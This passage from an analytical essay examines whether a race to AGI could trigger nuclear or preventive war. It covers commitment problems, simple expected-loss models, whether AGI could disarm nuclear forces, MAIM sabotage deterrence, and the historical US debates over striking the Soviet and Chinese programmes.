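The hacked state would have a preventive motive to strike even if the hacking state admitted everything, listed the systems it had entered, and withdrew. The hacking state would still have the AGI, and would probably be stronger next year. It could sincerely promise not to use that strength against its rival, but nothing would hold it to that promise once the rival could no longer punish a breach. This is Fearon's commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms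 to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war.

The argument depends on the hacked state losing its ability to retaliate. If it can still retaliate with its submarines, the hacking state has a strong reason to keep its promise, however powerful its AGI becomes. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is minuscule next to that of the United States. Its nuclear forces still protect it from invasion, and America's much larger arsenal has not made it give up its weapons programme. Goldstein and Salib conclude that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race to AGI would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. Losing that power would be serious, but it would not give the United States a reason to start a nuclear war.

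### What striking costs and what waiting costs

A simple model helps show what the hacked state's leaders would have to believe before a strike made sense to them. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that the rival comes to dominate the hacked state if it waits | 0.5 |
| D | Loss from domination | 1 |
| s | Chance that a nuclear strike ends the danger of domination | 0.2 |
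| r | Chance that the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons | 0.9 |
| R | Loss from retaliation | 1 |

Waiting costs d·D, the chance of domination times the loss it would bring. Striking costs r·R + (1 − s)·d·D, because the hacked state risks retaliation and still faces domination if the strike fails. Subtracting one from the other leaves a short condition. Striking pays only if

s·d·D > r·R

The left side is the danger that the strike removes, and the right side is the danger that it adds. With the values in the table, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.9, so waiting is much the better choice. The two options would be equally bad only if the leaders thought domination was nine times as bad as nuclear retaliation.

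Few people would think that about their country, but some rulers might think it about themselves. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than his enemies care about removing him. But Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, whereas nobody knows how bad life would be if a rival won the race to AGI. That uncertainty ought to make leaders more cautious about striking, although a frightened cabinet could assume the worst.

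Fear of domination would not be enough on its own to make a strike worthwhile. If D and R are equal, even leaders who are certain that the rival will dominate them (d = 1) get only 0.2 on the left side, still far below 0.9. Panic would also have to make them more optimistic about their own attack. If they gave it a 70 per cent chance of ending the danger and put the chance of retaliation at 60 per cent, striking would be just worthwhile. Desperate governments have talked themselves into attacks that were likely to end badly. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives Japan in 1941 as an example.

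The result is most sensitive to r, which would be much lower if the hacking state had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. With r at 0.05 and everything else unchanged, the comparison is 0.1 against 0.05, and striking is the better option in the model. This does not mean the leaders would strike, because the model omits other things that might restrain them, such as the taboo on nuclear use or fear of what other nuclear powers would do. The result does suggest that having AGI would be riskier for a state that cannot retaliate.

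### Fear of the other side's fear

In the model so far, the rival launches a nuclear attack on the hacked state only if the hacked state strikes first. Let w be the chance that the rival strikes first if the hacked state waits. The expected loss from waiting is now w·R + (1 − w)·d·D, and the expected loss from striking is unchanged.

With r at 0.9, fear of attack does not justify striking first. The expected loss from striking is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, more than the 1 that the hacked state would lose if the rival were certain to attack. Fear of attack matters only if the leaders also think that striking first would give them a good chance of escaping retaliation. If they lower r to 0.5, the expected loss is 0.9 from striking and 0.5 + 0.5w from waiting. Striking then brings the smaller loss only if w is above 0.8, meaning that the leaders are more than 80 per cent sure an attack is coming. They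 would also have to believe that they had an even chance of avoiding retaliation from a state with AGI, which is hard to justify.

Unlike the other numbers, the chance w depends partly on what the rival thinks the hacked state will do. Schelling (1958) studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, using the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling described a possible "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side adds its fear of what the other fears. He asked whether this effect could trap two rational players who understood their predicament.

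The outcome depends heavily on the strength of this feedback, as in another invented example. Each government starts by giving the other a 10 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, then adds half the fear it thinks the other feels. Its estimate rises from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20, well below 80. If each adds nine-tenths instead, the estimates climb until each is certain the other will attack. The estimates pass 80 per cent only if each government adds more than seven-eighths.

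Hacking could strengthen the feedback. A hacked state that doubts its communications may put bombers in the air or send out its mobile missiles so that they survive an attack, and from outside this looks much like preparing to launch one. The hacking state may also be reading the cabinet's messages. It could be calmed by ministers writing that they have no wish to strike, but it would also see any plans a general circulates for a strike in case one becomes necessary. The hacked state's leaders know that someone may be reading their messages, so they may start to fear the hacking state's reaction to a discussion they have not finished.

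Warning systems make this harder to manage because they can fail in opposite ways. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling writes that one may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that the second error could provoke a mistaken attack on the enemy. On a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that thinks hackers may have blinded its sensors will want to avoid missing an attack, so it will probably accept more false alarms.

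Fearon thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come from reciprocal fear during an intense crisis or the first stage of a war, when the temptation to strike first makes both sides more afraid. He doubts that a leader would plan a surprise attack just because AGI had improved the odds, since few political aims would be worth the risk.

### Where the model fails

The model has a flaw that matters a good deal once w is included. When calculating the expected loss from striking, it adds the loss from domination to the loss from retaliation, although a country that has suffered full nuclear retaliation has little left to dominate. When calculating the expected loss from waiting, it treats domination and nuclear attack as alternatives. If it treated domination and retaliation as alternatives too, the expected loss from striking would be r·R + (1 − r)·(1 − s)·d·D. With the original numbers,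 this is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so waiting is still better. But with r at 0.5, the expected loss from striking falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the chance of attack above which striking is better falls from 80 per cent to 40. The conclusion that waiting is better when no attack is coming is therefore fairly robust, but the 80 per cent threshold depends on how the model combines the losses.

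The model also treats s and r as separate numbers, but both depend on which targets the hacked state chooses. A strike on the data centres that run the AGI might raise s but would leave the rival able to retaliate with its missiles, while a strike on the missiles might lower r but leave the AGI running. To raise s and lower r together, the hacked state would have to strike both targets at once, against a rival that may be watching its preparations.

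Retaliation can also vary in scale, and Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a long-running dispute over how much that matters. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of a rival's arsenal is nearly pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Leaders who take the second view will find it easier to persuade themselves to strike first, since they can count a smaller R as a success.

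Finally, leaders in the model choose only once, between two options. Real leaders could disconnect networks, negotiate or retaliate without nuclear weapons. They could also wait today and strike tomorrow, as long as their weapons still worked. That makes waiting more attractive than it is in the model, except to leaders who think tomorrow will be too late.

### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear state

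Nearly every number in the model depends on whether the hacked state can still retaliate. If it can, the rival is unlikely to dominate it and would risk heavy losses by attacking, so d and w are both low. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this for a state that has taken care to protect its forces.

Fearon complains that much of the debate is like Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, no defence is possible and there is nothing to discuss. He therefore considers the proposed threats one by one. If the threat is that an AGI could break into the command system, the state should isolate that system much more strictly from other networks. The AGI might still blackmail or brainwash the people who run the system, or the country's leaders. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about that, but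 he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

His main argument is that nobody can test a disarming strike. Hitting all of a state's nuclear forces at once would take thousands of uncertain steps. Suppose a plan has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must work. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the plan has about a 37 per cent chance. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, the plan's chance rises to about 90 per cent. The attacker would need to know which figure is right before risking the country on the plan, and a simulation cannot show this because it is built on the same guesses. An AGI could write a better plan but would still have no way to check it.

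A defender can easily add to the uncertainty. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a private room, no AGI can know the result before the order goes out. Decoys multiply the targets, and Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer. A state that feared for its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Other states could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the rival's territory. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

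Some of these remedies would help only a state that had already adopted them. A government that discovers an intrusion can toss coins and send out decoys within a day, but it can't design a new torpedo or rebuild its command network that quickly. Fearon also accepts that restoring a threatened deterrent may create new dangers. Air gaps can fail, as Stuxnet showed, but Fearon, like Acton, expects any loss of a command system to be temporary. To remove the nuclear threat, an intruder would also have to attack physically or overthrow the government.

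Fearon also points out that if each side thinks the other may have got into its military systems, neither can be confident that any complicated operation will work, and when something breaks, neither knows whether to blame the enemy or itself. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides were about equally exposed. In a crisis over AGI they probably would not be, because the hacking state could use its AGI to find intruders in its own networks, leaving only the hacked state in doubt about its systems. Fearon recognises this problem for conventional war, where he thinks a one-sided ability of this kind could greatly help the state that has it, at least for a time.

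In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered each way to disarm a nuclear state, and they think submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes on the surface. But navies can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and Tom Stefanick, a researcher Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The US Navy has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

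Mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. Current AI is good at recognising a truck in a huge collection of images, and the United States probably already has more images than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy said that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can use simple countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, deploying dummy launchers, and driving the real ones faster, although driving faster makes accidents more likely.

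They are more sceptical about missile defence. A defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit missiles that may number in the hundreds and travel at 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimated that a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and said that it would not stop Russia's.

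They are least sure about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some command bunkers were never hard to find, but they lie about 700 metres underground, where a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon would not destroy them. Hacking might be more effective, though Winter-Levy, like Acton, thinks it might mainly delay retaliation. The intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, risking discovery, and testing its malware there could look like the start of a war. Even a successful hack might not prevent Russian retaliation, because Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to retaliate if the country's leadership had been destroyed.

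Two policy analysts made these judgements, based largely on unclassified research. Their confidence also depends on states having time to adapt. Winter-Levy said that if AI advances faster than a threatened state can respond, dangerous "windows" of vulnerability could open. He added that some advances would be hard to see. Other states might not notice that a rival had become much better at analysing pictures it already had, though they would notice it filling the ocean with sensors.

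Other writers think AGI could do much more. According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligent AI would locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure he is right, because warheads are simple devices by modern standards and nobody can hack them directly over a network.

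Pimpale's more detailed case is mostly about cost. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Defence would become cheaper than attack if AI did most of the design and management work and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s such savings could pay for radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres below the surface, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. In his estimate, a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against it.

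Pimpale answers one of Fearon's objections by forecasting cheaper satellites and interceptors, since expense has helped keep disarming strikes out of reach. He does less to answer the objection about testing, because these systems would still have to work together the first time they were used. Nearly everything on his list is also hardware that a rival would see going up over several years. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, though flaws found by AI could confuse or delay them. So even the more alarming forecasts give the hacked state little reason to think that an intrusion alone has disarmed it, though it would have much more reason if the intrusion came after several years of launches.

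### What leaders believe

Even if all of these arguments are correct, they may not reassure the people who have to decide. Mueller argues that the actual pace and effects of AGI matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe and expect about them. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A false belief would have the same effect. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, likewise treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as shaping the risks states will take with AI in their nuclear forces.

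Mueller observes that leaders generally avoid large risks when they know they are taking them, and that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. He does not predict war, and he sees no reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Much of what leaders hear about AGI comes from companies and individuals who, he notes, have strong incentives to exaggerate its power to attract investment. A cabinet that had spent years hearing that AGI would be a decisive weapon might give d a very high value at the start of the crisis, and would then find it hard to lower that value within hours.

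Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine an adviser telling the American president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. She doubted that the president would accept this, or be sure enough to act on it. The leaders of a hacked state would hear a similar claim, that the rival's AGI can now find or disable all of their weapons, and they should be just as doubtful. They are also better placed to check, because the rival can't rehearse a disarming strike, while they can send a practice message to their missile crews or order a bomber into the air and see whether anyone obeys. A correct reply would show that the link was working that day, though an intruder saving an attack for the real order would presumably let the practice message through.

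## Whether the danger is greater before or after AGI exists

The danger of nuclear war may be greater after one state gets AGI than before, because leaders are more likely to believe that a rival's AGI threatens their nuclear forces when their own investigators have just found it at work in military networks. Several writers place the greatest danger earlier. Some expect states to misjudge each other while nobody knows how close AGI is, and others expect states to attack a rival's AI projects before they are finished. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make preventive war over AI less likely, notes that writers also "vary dramatically" in how probable they think such a war is.

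The line between before and after AGI is blurred because leaders react when they conclude that a rival has AGI, which might be months after the rival builds it. During those months, the hacked state has no new motive to attack, even though its position may be getting worse.

### What the discovery changes

Before AGI exists, many leaders doubt that it will arrive soon or matter as much as enthusiasts claim. Rendall and colleagues think this complacency could lead governments to neglect the risk of AI escaping human control, but may also make preventive war less likely. If the doubt disappeared, they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.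 An intrusion would remove much of the doubt, though it would not prove that such a cycle had begun.

Before AGI exists, a rival training a large model in its own data centre has also done nothing to other countries. Their leaders would struggle to convince allies, parliament or the officers who would have to carry out the order that bombing the data centre was justified. Once AGI exists, a government that has found hostile software in its command network can call an attack self-defence.

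The last change is how much time leaders think they have. A state that is behind in AI can normally try to catch up by hiring researchers, buying chips and stealing designs. Once its rival has AGI and is inside its networks, its leaders may expect their position to worsen every week and their nuclear weapons to become less reliable.

The claim that AGI makes the danger greater depends on proof, grievance and a shrinking window for action all occurring together. States have lived with each of these pressures separately. In December 2020, for example, Americans discovered that hackers had got into several government departments through software from the company SolarWinds. The United States blamed Russian intelligence, imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats.

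Leaders might believe in AGI well before it exists, which would bring some of the danger forward. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American policy institute IAPS, argues that China will follow American AI development closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. If so, Chinese leaders' beliefs about the threat would stay fairly close to the facts. However, the paper also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders can also think AI will decide economic competition without thinking it could find their submarines.

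### Which side would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios in which a state might be tempted to launch a preventive attack because of AGI. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings.

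The second finding supports the view that the danger is greater after AGI exists, but with a different likely attacker. A state that attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI already has it, so in this crisis the attacker would be the hacking state, perhaps trying to destroy the hacked state's own AI projects. The hacked state's leaders could foresee this, which would give them more reason to attack first.

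Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the later version at length in *Import AI 430* (2025). According to Clark, that version uses four variables to judge the pressure for a preventive attack. When applied to a hacked state, some of these variables indicate more pressure and others less.

| Variable | Before AGI | After the discovery of AGI and an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders disagree about whether it is coming | Leaders see evidence of it and may expect it to be fast |
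| Whether an attack would prevent the shift | More likely, if the work depends on a few large data centres | Less likely, if copies of the AGI run in many places |
| What an attack would cost | Possible nuclear retaliation, though nobody may trace covert sabotage | At least as much, with a rival on alert and better armed |
| Whether leaders think conflict is inevitable | Less likely | More likely, since the rival seems to have started it |

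Once leaders discovered that AGI existed, they would have a stronger motive to attack but a smaller chance of success. A calm government would consider both changes, but a frightened one might notice only the stronger motive.

The same research gives a reason to worry about the period before AGI exists. According to the passages Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark points out that people who try to convince governments of AI's importance may therefore make such an attack more likely. If they succeed before AGI exists, governments will fear the shift in power while an attack has its best chance of preventing it.

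### Kreps and the ambiguous years

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the collection she and colleagues produced that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She thinks states blunder into crises mainly because they are uncertain about each other, and much less because of what their weapons can do.

Kreps bases this on the security dilemma as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others may be unable to tell whether the steps are defensive, so they assume the worst and respond in kind. They may also think they will face a stronger enemy if they wait. She argues that AI makes this worse because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders have trouble assessing. Companies also own much of this, and their aims and schedules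 can differ from their governments'.

Kreps therefore thinks that fast, open development could be safer than slow, secret development, because rivals would spend less time guessing. She also expects AGI to help. A well-designed system could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the economy, and show leaders the risks in their own plans. Governments could agree to test their systems on common assumptions and compare the results, without sharing the systems themselves, so that both sides had similar expectations of where a given move would lead.

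Kreps's argument assumes that governments and rival companies can see roughly how AI is progressing, for example from published test results and developers' use of computing power. That assumption fails in a crisis that begins with the discovery of a secret AGI and a secret intrusion. She recognises the incentive for secrecy and suggests that China, for instance, might hide its progress to gain an advantage. The hacked state's leaders would also have little reason to trust a forecast from the hacking state's AGI, and could not fully trust one from their own computers.

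The hacked state would still be uncertain after AGI arrived, because it would not know what the AGI could do or how far the intrusion went. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty causes miscalculation, but the uncertainty could be at its worst in the weeks after the state discovered the intrusion.

Kreps's historical example fits a danger after AGI exists better than one before it. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. All of these crises happened after nuclear weapons had been built. The most dangerous, over Cuba, came 17 years after the first atomic bomb, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. If AGI is like the bomb, this is evidence that the period after it arrives is dangerous, particularly while one side is well ahead.

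### Attacks on a rival that is close

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects the danger to come from speed. In another chapter of the collection, he describes a "preemptive war" (preventive, by the usual definitions) in which a state attacks to stop another from achieving or deploying AI that it sees as an intolerable future threat. The attacker might expect the rival's AI to make its defences obsolete or to open a huge gap in economic growth.

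Brundage thinks the usual reasons for doubting that such a war will happen are weaker for AI. During the Cold War, the superpowers had many years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, hold talks between their militaries and agree on confidence-building measures. AI companies can gain or lose a lead within weeks or months, so states may think they have very little time before a rival is out of reach. He predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. War could come as a rival nears this point, although his definition of such a war also covers an attack on a state that has the AI but has not yet deployed it.

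In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect states to act early, but mostly through sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no superpower would accept a rival with far more powerful AI, because it could not trust the rival to keep its promises or to keep control of the system. It would disable the rival's project first, through anything from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from trying to dominate the others. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

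*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) makes a similar prediction using a simple game. It models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The two countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but in the model's dominant equilibrium they sabotage each other.

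MAIM has drawn heavy criticism, much of it from RAND. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats objections he made earlier with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They add that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that nobody knows which level of progress should trigger an attack. Each side would be nearly paranoid about the other, which would likely lead to what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

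Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to these and other critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. They also questioned whether a victim could identify its saboteur. David Abecassis argued that AI might improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene, and that losing a project to sabotage would be too small a loss to deter a determined rival. Jason Ross Arnold warned that states cannot see each other's progress well and that a sudden jump could surprise them.

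Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say that most projections give AI months or years, rather than days, to reach superintelligence after it takes over its own development. They argue that sabotage would work because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, the companies' security is poor, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. They add that it would stop a project whether or not anyone knew who did it. They would have states start with mild sabotage and escalate, to give the rival a chance to stop. They don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid.

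The two sides disagree partly about how much an attacker would have to destroy. Sabotaging one large training run is much easier than shutting down a country's whole AI industry, and a delay of a few months might be enough in some crises but useless in others. The reply about attribution works better as a theory of deterrence than as a guide to crises, because anonymous sabotage may slow a project as effectively as open sabotage but leaves the victim to guess, perhaps wrongly, who was responsible.

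Even if MAIM's supporters are right, it doesn't follow that nuclear war is more likely before AGI exists than after. They expect states to start with non-nuclear sabotage, which gives frightened leaders something to try before nuclear weapons. The development they want to deter may also come after AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja think "AGI" is too vague a threshold for deterrence, so they propose to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. Systems that could do this would probably count as AGI under many definitions.

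MAIM does weaken the claim that leaders have no injury to respond to before AGI. If states regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, they will find foreign malware in their computers long before any of them has AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war to sabotage if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so this is perhaps the most worrying case before AGI.

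Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others, with discoveries still needing validation and products still needing factories. He therefore rejects the idea of a single dangerous moment, because at no point could either side dominate the other. He thinks American and Chinese officials see a long competition, and he expects them to stay calm as long as they do. But a crisis can be sudden even if the technology develops gradually, since leaders can learn overnight that a rival has been in their systems for a year.

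### How long the unequal period lasts

A state with a decisive lead could prevent a nuclear response, which is one objection to the claim that the danger is greater after AGI exists. Mazarr makes a similar argument against MAIM, saying that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack. The hacked state might then lose its independence without a nuclear war. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes apply here too, though Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

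Leaders who expected to lose their weapons would feel the greatest pressure to use them just before that happened. A decisive lead might therefore shorten the dangerous period, but it would also increase the danger during it.

The unequal period could also end because the hacked state gets AGI too. Brundage thinks leading AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work, so other countries would be close behind, limited mainly by their computing power. Rendall and colleagues cite others who argue that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If the United States and China got AGI a few months apart, the side without it would have reason to despair for only a short time.

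On the other side, Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. A three-month lead would matter much more if AI did several years' research in that time. IAPS adds that China may be left working on different designs if its developers keep doubting language models and those models succeed. The hacking state could also use its AGI to find spies and fix its own security flaws, which would make theft harder when the hacked state most needed to steal.

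Getting AGI would not immediately make the hacked state safe. Its engineers would still have to remove the intruder and check their systems, and its AGI might run on far fewer chips. But its leaders would have less reason to expect their position to worsen over the next month.

To compare the two periods, it helps to separate the risk per month from the total. If the risk of nuclear war is p each month, the chance of at least one war in n months is

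1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses invented risks. It assumes that each month is ten times as dangerous after AGI as before.

| Period | Risk per month | Length | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0.2% | 36 months | 7.0% |
| After AGI, if the rival catches up fast | 2% | 3 months | 5.9% |
| After AGI, if it takes longer | 2% | 6 months | 11.4% |
| After AGI, if it takes a year | 2% | 12 months | 21.5% |

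With these numbers, the two periods carry equal total risk if the unequal period lasts a little over three and a half months. If it is shorter, the years before AGI carry more total risk, even though each month in them is much safer. People who disagree about when the danger is greatest may therefore agree about how dangerous a month is in each period, and disagree only about how long the periods last.

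Kreps's view makes more sense in these terms, because she assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. At 0.2 per cent a month, the total risk over 15 years would be about 30 per cent, far more than over six months at 2 per cent a month. Her conclusion would hold even if each month of the ambiguous years were quite safe. On Brundage's forecast, only a little over a year remained as of October 2026, and the same monthly risk over that period adds up to about 3 per cent.

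The 2 per cent figure also assumes that the hacked state discovers the intrusion. AGI might arrive without any intrusion, or with one that nobody finds. If the chance of discovery is only 50 per cent, and the risk without discovery is negligible, the total for six months falls from 11.4 per cent to 5.7 per cent, less than the 7.0 per cent for the three years before AGI. With these figures, the period after AGI is more dangerous only if the chance of discovery is above about 61 per cent. The risk would also vary from month to month, and would probably be highest just after the discovery, before engineers had secured the most important systems.

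### The American debates on preventive war

The nearest historical cases are American debates over the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and some prominent people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government did not adopt this idea, and it thought it had time before the Soviets built a bomb. In July 1949 American intelligence put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

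The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the American debate over attacking first became more serious. In April 1950, NSC 68, a secret US policy paper, estimated that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. NSC 68 rejected a surprise attack because the bombing probably would not force the Soviet government to surrender, the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

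In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea with Soviet support. Two months later Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the commandant of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman then told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

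American leaders at that point had rough equivalents of everything that is supposed to make the period after AGI dangerous. The Soviet test had proved that the Soviets had the bomb, the Korean War was a grievance, and NSC 68 described a window that would close in about four years. They still decided against attacking. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower raised the question again, asking his Secretary of State whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best available moment. By January 1955, his government's formal security policy had rejected preventive war.

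The debate over China was about a smaller threat. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, explore whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In April 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage an attack would cause. On 15 September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, but left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting or if the Soviet Union would join in. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

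Both debates fit the variables in the RAND research fairly well. American leaders held back when they thought an attack would not work, as in 1950, or that the shift in power would be small, as in 1964. The condition about existing hostilities is less reassuring, because it suggests that officials who reject an unprovoked attack may reconsider once provoked, and the leaders of a hacked state would believe they had been provoked.

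The cases are weaker evidence about the hacked state than they appear. The United States had a nuclear monopoly or lead in both, so its position was closer to the hacking state's. The hacked state had more in common with the Soviet Union of 1945 to 1949, which faced a rival with a weapon it lacked. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States. It kept a large army in Europe and built its own bomb faster with the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs. But it had no nuclear weapons then, so its restraint is little evidence of what a nuclear-armed state would do in the same position. No one in the American debates believed that an enemy was inside their command systems. Americans also worried about losing their advantage over a period of years, which left time for policy papers, public arguments and reconsideration.

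The absence of war is also weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems. About 60 months passed between the Soviet test and the autumn of 1954. If the risk of a preventive war had been 2 per cent a month, the chance of avoiding one for all 60 months would still have been about 30 per cent. The record therefore can't rule out the higher monthly risk in the table. It is stronger evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a month, which would have left less than a one in twenty chance of avoiding war.

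## How little time leaders have, and where the deadlines come from

American leaders argued about preventive war for years, but if Russia launched missiles at the United States, the president would have only minutes to decide whether to fire back before they landed. The missiles' flight time sets that deadline, and officers who can track them can calculate it. Leaders who discover that their systems have been hacked face no such deadline. They may feel just as rushed, but only because they believe they are losing control of their weapons, and they may be wrong. They would be in the worst position if a missile warning arrived on sensors they already knew were hacked.

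### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, according to *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (Wright, Hartung and Gronlund, 2020). In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), former launch officer Bruce Blair worked out how American officers and the president would spend that time. The table follows his account.

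| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
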